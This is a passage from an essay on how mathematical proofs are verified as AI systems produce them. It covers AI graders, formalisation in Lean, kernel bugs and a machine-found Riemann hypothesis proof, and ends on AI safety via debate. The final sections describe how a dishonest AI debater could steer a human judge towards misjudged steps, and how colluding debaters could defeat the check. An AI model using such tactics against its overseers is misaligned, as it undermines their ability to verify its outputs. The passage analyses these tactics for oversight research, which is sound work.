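which gives an e of about 5%. An AI grader that never made a mistake would then agree with a single marker on only about 95% of proofs, and the experiment would count the other 5% against it.

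Now suppose that 5% of the proofs are deceptive and every marker makes the same mistake about them. The markers still agree on these proofs, so overall agreement of 90% is compatible with each marker being wrong about 10% of all proofs, twice the earlier estimate. An AI grader trained on their marks could learn the shared mistakes, which would raise its measured agreement with the markers. Agreement with markers is therefore evidence of correctness only to the extent that the markers are right.

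Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench, also from 2025 and named after the International Mathematical Olympiad, includes 60 problems that require proofs and a separate set of 1,000 human-graded solutions for testing AI graders. On the 60 problems, the total scores an automatic grader gave to AI models correlated at more than 0.9 with the totals from human experts. The grader had a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem, which nobody has for an open problem.

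Many verdicts can also be wrong even when total scores correlate highly. Suppose a grader accepts every correct proof and one in ten incorrect ones. It gives a score of 28% to a system that is right 20% of the time, and 64% to one that is right 60% of the time. Its scores would rank systems perfectly and have a correlation of 1 with the true scores. But if only 1% of the proofs submitted for a hard problem are correct, the grader accepts that 1% along with another 9.9% that are wrong, so about ten of every eleven accepted proofs are wrong. The grader would therefore be of little help in deciding whether an AI model had solved the problem, though it would be very useful for comparing models.

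### First Proof and the location of the gaps

When a research problem has no published solution, a specialist's report usually serves as the reference. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on such problems, released the results of its second batch in June 2026. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best system solved six of the ten problems. More recent models may do better.

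The referees' comments are more informative than the score. According to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some answers were wrong, and others lacked full citations, although every system had been told to include them. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the project's editors, said the referees noticed an unusual "texture" in some answers, which had many citations for routine steps and less detail at the hardest points.

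Human authors normally leave out routine steps and explain hard ones, so readers may take a missing step as a sign that it is easy. Weber's participants trusted colleagues in this way, but the disputed student proof shows that readers can disagree about even a true step when its reason is missing. When a proof instead explains the routine steps and skips the hard ones, referees should probably spend most of their time on the steps it explains least. A circular argument can be as easy to miss as a gap. For example, a proof that one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two combined may rely on the fact that a straight line is the shortest path between two points, which is nearly the same claim.

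Ten problems are too few to estimate how often AI systems make each kind of error, and a score of six doesn't indicate how often a second panel of referees would have reached the same verdicts. Checking a proof can also cost far more than writing it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved several of the problems for $117 in computing charges, while another system's charges were nearly $4,800, and specialists had to read the answers from both.

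### When a proof assistant checks a human verdict

Formalising a proof can expose errors that a group of markers share. In *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks*, Gwern distinguishes mistakes in the proof of a true theorem from mistakes in the proof of a false one. Human reviewers who accept a flawed proof of a true theorem are still right about the result. Formalisation can expose either kind of mistake, but an expert who finds a gap will often try to repair it, and if the repair succeeds, only the original argument is lost.

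In 2013 Vladimir Shchur published a theorem in geometry with an incomplete proof that the referees had accepted. Sébastien Gouëzel found the gap while formalising the proof in Isabelle, and in 2019 he and Shchur published a corrected proof of the theorem, which Isabelle had checked.

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. After several years, the 12 referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. Hales then led a project that formalised a proof in HOL Light and Isabelle, confirming the theorem in 2014. The formal proof follows a revised version of the argument, so it supports the referees' confidence in the theorem more directly than their judgement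 of the original proof.

People have also caught errors that a checker missed. Lean's kernel accepted the false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, but anyone who reviewed it could see that the proof relied on a cheat. When a person and a proof assistant disagree, somebody still has to find the step, definition or piece of code responsible.

We can't estimate from these cases how often accepted proofs are wrong. Formalising a research proof has usually taken months or years, so mathematicians have chosen famous theorems or ones they had a special reason to doubt. A better study would take a random sample of proofs that human markers had accepted, formalise them, and count the ones that needed repair. Such a study is becoming more practical as AI systems make formalisation easier, though somebody would still have to review every formal statement in the sample.

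## Whether a proof needs human acceptance to count

Formalising a sample of accepted proofs would test human verdicts against the proof assistant as the standard. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued for the reverse, that belief in a theorem is justified by the way people read, use and criticise it, and that a formal check cannot replace this.

### Social processes and program verification

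Their paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, attacked attempts to prove formally that software meets its specification. It starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, who look for holes. If it survives, referees read it. Later readers put it in their own words, generalise it and apply it elsewhere, and someone may find an error at any stage. Publication alone does little to get a theorem believed. The three cite Stanisław Ulam's estimate of 200,000 new theorems a year, most of which mathematicians ignore.

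In one of their stories, two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find an error in the other's. A third group then produced a new proof that agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese group began to reconsider. Nobody had located the mistake, but mathematicians now had a reason to favour the American result.

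The paper argues that formal proofs about programs would never get this treatment because they are long and full of trivial detail, and nobody would explain one to a colleague at a blackboard. It concludes that program verification was bound to fail.

Leslie Lamport replied in a letter to the same journal that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that a vote doesn't decide which. Both sides could be right, because Lamport was writing about what makes a theorem correct, while the paper was about what makes people confident in it.

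The forecast about software has not held up well. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs to the developers. They found no wrong-code errors in the part of the CompCert compiler that has a machine-checked correctness proof, after about six years of processor time. Few people can have read that proof, so its reliability did not come from having many readers.

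The sociologist Donald MacKenzie followed the dispute in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). One of his cases is VIPER, a microprocessor that British defence scientists designed in the 1980s and described as proved correct. Their argument combined a handwritten proof, a partial machine-checked one and systematic testing. A company that had licensed the design sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, claiming that this was not a proof, but went into liquidation before a court could rule. Engineers and logicians had used the word "proof" for different standards, and a formal definition of "derivation" would have settled which parts of the argument met the stricter standard.

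### Informal proofs that could become derivations

Lamport's reply leaves open what makes ordinary published proofs correct, since they look nothing like derivations. A common answer is that they are correct if someone could turn them into derivations. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, by Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, Dierk Schleicher says that a proof convinces an educated reader that a formal proof "can be constructed". The philosopher Jody Azzouni gave a version of this view in 2004, in which ordinary proofs indicate derivations. He used it to explain why mathematicians agree so much more than people in other fields. John Burgess, in *Rigor and Structure* (2015), requires a proof to give enough steps to convince the reader that it could be fully broken down into obvious ones.

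Requiring only that a translation be possible is too weak. Every provable theorem has a derivation, so a translator who may add new ideas can turn any bad proof of the theorem into a good one. The student proof that assumed n was a multiple of 3 would then pass. Yacin Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (2022) therefore requires that the translation be routine. Trained readers know many large steps, such as "by induction", each of which abbreviates a pattern that somebody has justified with smaller steps. They can expand a correct proof by replacing these large steps with the smaller ones, without finding a new argument.

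Jeremy Avigad's *Reliability of Mathematical Inference* (2021) addresses a further difficulty, the fragility of derivations. If a derivation has 10,000 steps and its author has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making an error at each step, the chance of no error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Avigad argues that mathematicians do much better because they organise proofs to limit the effect of errors, for instance by dividing them into parts they can understand and check separately.

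Sometimes an error in a published proof spreads to later work. In 1970 Noel Baker published a theorem about the regions of the complex plane that certain functions map onto themselves. About fifty years later, Julien Duval noticed a flaw, and Lasse Rempe and David Sixsmith showed that a key step is false even for the simple function eᶻ + z. According to Bayer and colleagues, Baker's theorem is now an open question, as are the main results of several papers that relied on it, some of them 35 years old. Other mathematicians had developed the faulty method further because they found it so useful.

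DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis counted this kind of use as a test of a theorem, but here it spread the error for decades. The case also counts against Efim Zelmanov's suggestion, which he calls controversial, that in practice a proof is whatever all mathematicians consider to be one. On that view, Baker's argument was a proof until Duval read it. It is more natural to think, as the derivation view implies, that the argument was never a proof and everybody was mistaken.

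Yehuda Rav objected to that view in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999). He imagined an oracle called Pythiagora that answers any mathematical question correctly and at once. Mathematicians would lose much by relying on it, because their attempts to prove conjectures such as Goldbach's have produced methods and concepts that matter more than the answers. Rav thought that proofs carry this knowledge and that translating them into a formal system loses it. This is a strong objection to the idea that derivations contain everything valuable in a proof, but it doesn't show that an informal proof can be correct without a corresponding derivation.

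Until recently, mathematicians mostly took it on faith that a proof "could become a derivation". Thomas Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof. Translation at that speed makes it possible to test the derivation view on particular papers. But the test requires translating the paper's own argument, and an AI system may supply a different argument, as the Navier–Stokes case showed.

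### A proof in 17 million lines

After OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) made a stronger version of the 1979 argument in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They hold that an unreadable machine-made proof does not function as a proof, even if Lean accepts it, because Lean's verdict conveys only one bit of information. They also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems.

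On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages would take almost seven years at 100 pages a day.

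A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which declared "full confidence" in the proof. Experts had already examined the statement, which was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, and several checkers accepted the exported proof. This was also a social process with many independent participants, but they examined the statement and the checking, and nobody had to follow the argument.

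The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, requires more than a formally verified proof. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove a generalised form of the hypothesis. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo may be able to repair them, but the case shows how slow it can be, even for an expert, to check an argument that long.

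Acceptance by a few people is even weaker evidence when nobody else can check the proof. OpenAI says that one of its models has proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another Clay problem. According to Hindustan Times, the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

### Changing definitions

DeMillo and Lipton begin their case against formal proof with definitions. In 1750 Leonhard Euler stated that the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a polyhedron satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. But a square picture frame with flat faces can have 16, 32 and 16, which gives 0, and a cube with a cubical hole inside it has 16, 24 and 12, which gives 4. Mathematicians took another hundred years to settle on a definition of a polyhedron that excludes such cases. DeMillo and Lipton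 expect AI-written definitions to need the same kind of debate, and think the possible interactions between definitions will become too numerous to control.

They are right that no checker could have determined what Euler ought to mean by "polyhedron". The worry about interactions is weaker, because only some of the definitions affect whether the final theorem is true as stated, and Alpöge's theorem uses Mathlib's definitions. If Claude defined a new concept badly somewhere in Alpöge's library, lemmas about it would not mean what their names suggest, but the kernel would still check that the final theorem follows from what the lemmas actually state. The bad definition would mislead only someone who wanted to use those lemmas for another purpose. With 175,187 modules in the library, that could become a serious problem for later research, but it is no reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis.

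### Who checks the checkers

DeMillo and Lipton also argue that Lean hides a regress of trust. Anyone who relies on Lean's check must trust the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system and, they add, the language model that wrote the proof. The kernel checks the model's proof like any other, so the model belongs on this list only as a possible attacker.

Those who doubt the compiler cite Ken Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which describes a compiler that inserts a back door into the login program. It also inserts the same trick into every new copy of itself, so nobody can find it by reading the source code. This attack is real, but there can still be good evidence that a compiler is free of it. David A. Wheeler's countermeasure uses a second, unrelated compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source. The resulting compiler then compiles that source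 again, and any difference between its output and the suspect compiler reveals tampering, provided the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick. Checking a proof with kernels written in different languages makes a hidden attack harder for a similar reason.

Their main recent evidence is the false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, which both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted. They attribute this to "shared architectural blind spots", but Lean's postmortem, excerpted on Tildes, contradicts them, since the two programs had unrelated bugs. Lean4Lean would have been a better example, because it copied the kernel's error. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual defence, that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This is too optimistic when kernels share copied code or implement features that everybody finds difficult.

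DeMillo and Lipton also credit Terence Tao with the phrase "summer of Lean soundness bugs", from an October post on Lean's reliability. The post may be by Hales, who wrote a guest article for Tao's blog that month. The bugs are good evidence that an accepted proof can be wrong, but they give little reason to think such errors can't be found.

Lean's developers have responded to the regress by verifying more of the checkers. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), he had only just created con-leche, a verified Lean checker, when the community needed it for Alpöge's proof. The joint statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) says that con-leche and another checker have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. These guarantees cover faults in Lean's logic as well as programming errors. Someone still has to trust set theory,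 the hardware, and whatever checked the proofs about con-leche.

These checks are also quick to repeat. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, records that nanoda checked the full export in less than 28 minutes. Andrew Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of models that wrote the proof, so it matters that other people repeated them.

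DeMillo and Lipton's most serious warning is about shared libraries. If one false lemma enters a library, every statement becomes provable from it by the principle of explosion, and later results may depend on the error without anyone noticing. A kernel bug could let such a lemma in. But the library stores its proofs, so a repaired kernel can recheck them all, and a program can list every theorem that depends on a rejected lemma. By contrast, Rempe and Sixsmith had to trace the consequences of Baker's mistake through the literature.

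### What an unread proof is good for

Even if the definitions are right and the checkers work, DeMillo and Lipton ask what use a proof is if nobody can learn from it. They value proofs for techniques that other people can adapt, and think a result without such techniques adds no more insight than the trillionth digit of π.

Knowing that a theorem is true can be useful even to someone who doesn't understand its proof. Building on Gary Miller's 1976 work, Eric Bach showed that, if a generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, a number n can be proved prime by doing a fixed calculation for each whole number up to 2(ln n)². A 100-digit number requires about 106,000 of these short calculations. According to unwire.hk, Alpöge's verified results include the generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, which is the one Bach's method needs. Anyone who believes the Lean proof can now rely on the method without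 understanding the proof, although mathematicians already had other ways to prove that a number is prime.

Formal checks also help people who do want to read proofs. Researchers cannot verify every result they build on, so they tend to trust authors they know and certain journals. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this a "trust bottleneck" and describes how formalisation lets people use results by strangers. It quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who points out that journals ask both whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting. Lean checks only whether a result is correct, so it will certify that 17 + 18 = 35 even though that is not interesting.

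Tao is concerned about what happens to mathematics when machines supply correct answers too quickly. The Indian Express reports that in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide people exploring the landscape but are not destinations in themselves. DeMillo and Lipton cite his argument that undigested machine solutions "contaminate" a problem by discouraging people from looking for better routes. In a September post quoted by Willison (2026), Tao also worried that even a rumour of progress can now set off a huge AI effort to finish a problem first, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising ideas secret.

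Some researchers already use Lean to establish priority. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes it as a time-stamp that lets people claim a theorem before writing an explanation. All of these effects could be harmful even if every proof were correct, so they are reasons to change how mathematicians publish and reward work, but they don't make the theorems less credible.

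DeMillo and Lipton propose a practical test in which an AI company sends someone to present one result in a short American Mathematical Society talk and answer questions. The society accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts for these talks. This would be a good test of whether anyone understands the result but a poor test of correctness, since no audience could find a subtle error in 250,000 pages during a talk. Alpöge himself might struggle with some of the questions. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he published before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics.

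### Rules and judgements that correct each other

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) explains how human judgement can be the standard for rules of inference even though a community can be wrong for fifty years. We justify an inference by showing that it follows a rule we accept, and a rule by showing that it agrees with inferences we accept. We change a rule if it permits an inference we refuse to draw, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. John Rawls later called the resulting agreement between rules and inferences reflective equilibrium.

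Copi's rule for "for all" was rejected in such a conflict because nobody would accept what it allowed people to derive. In the syllogism about cigarettes and addictive things, the rule stands. Many people accept the inference at first, but most would presumably change their minds after seeing how the premises could be true and the conclusion false. Human judgement decides both cases, though any particular judgement can be corrected.

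Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that people can reach an equilibrium even when their rules are bad. Many gamblers believe that black becomes more likely after a long run of red, and they might endorse this general rule as readily as each bet based on it. The usual reply is to widen the set of things that must agree to include probability theory and records of roulette results. For a deduction system, the wider set includes soundness proofs, counterexamples and the results of other systems. Experts accepted Baker's theorem before anyone noticed that the function eᶻ + z is a counterexample. Recognising the counterexample also took human judgement, but that judgement is much easier to get right than a verdict on a whole paper.

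### Asking a person about one step

Some proposals for supervising AI systems rely on the same difference between easy and hard judgements. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Suppose one debater reports the result of a calculation with 16 million steps and the other disputes it. The first states the intermediate result at the halfway point, and the second says which half contains an error. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 24 rounds the judge has only a single step to check.

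A debate about a proof can work in a similar way. The critic disputes one lemma, the defender proves it from simpler claims, and the critic then disputes one of those. This expands an informal proof towards a derivation, as Hamami describes, but expands only the disputed steps. It also suits the disagreements that Weber found among mathematicians. If the judge doubts that 3 divides n whenever it divides n², the defender can cite the theorem about primes.

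The method assumes that the judge can reliably assess single steps, including the ones a dishonest debater would choose. A low error rate on ordinary steps is not enough, because the debater can steer the argument towards a kind of step that people often misjudge. The method also assumes that the debaters do not collude and that an honest critic can find the error.

The last assumption can fail. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described arguments in which both debaters can know that something is wrong but neither can say where. For example, a debater might argue that a huge number is prime by dividing the possible factors into a million ranges and asserting that no range contains an actual factor. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing a factor. The honest critic then knows that at least one of the million assertions is false, but cannot tell which one to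 challenge.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in which the critic assigns a probability to each claim instead of having to name a false one. Their guarantee requires that small changes in these probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. Long chains of deduction seem likely to violate this condition. If the probability that each of 1,000 independent steps is correct falls from 1 to 0.999, the probability that all of them are correct falls to about 37%.

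Debate therefore seems most promising for informal arguments whose errors a capable critic can locate. The problems readers reported in Masullo's draft are an example, because a person can examine a specific objection without reading all 940 pages. If the debaters can state the disputed step formally, a kernel can check it, and the judge only has to decide whether the formal version matches what they meant.
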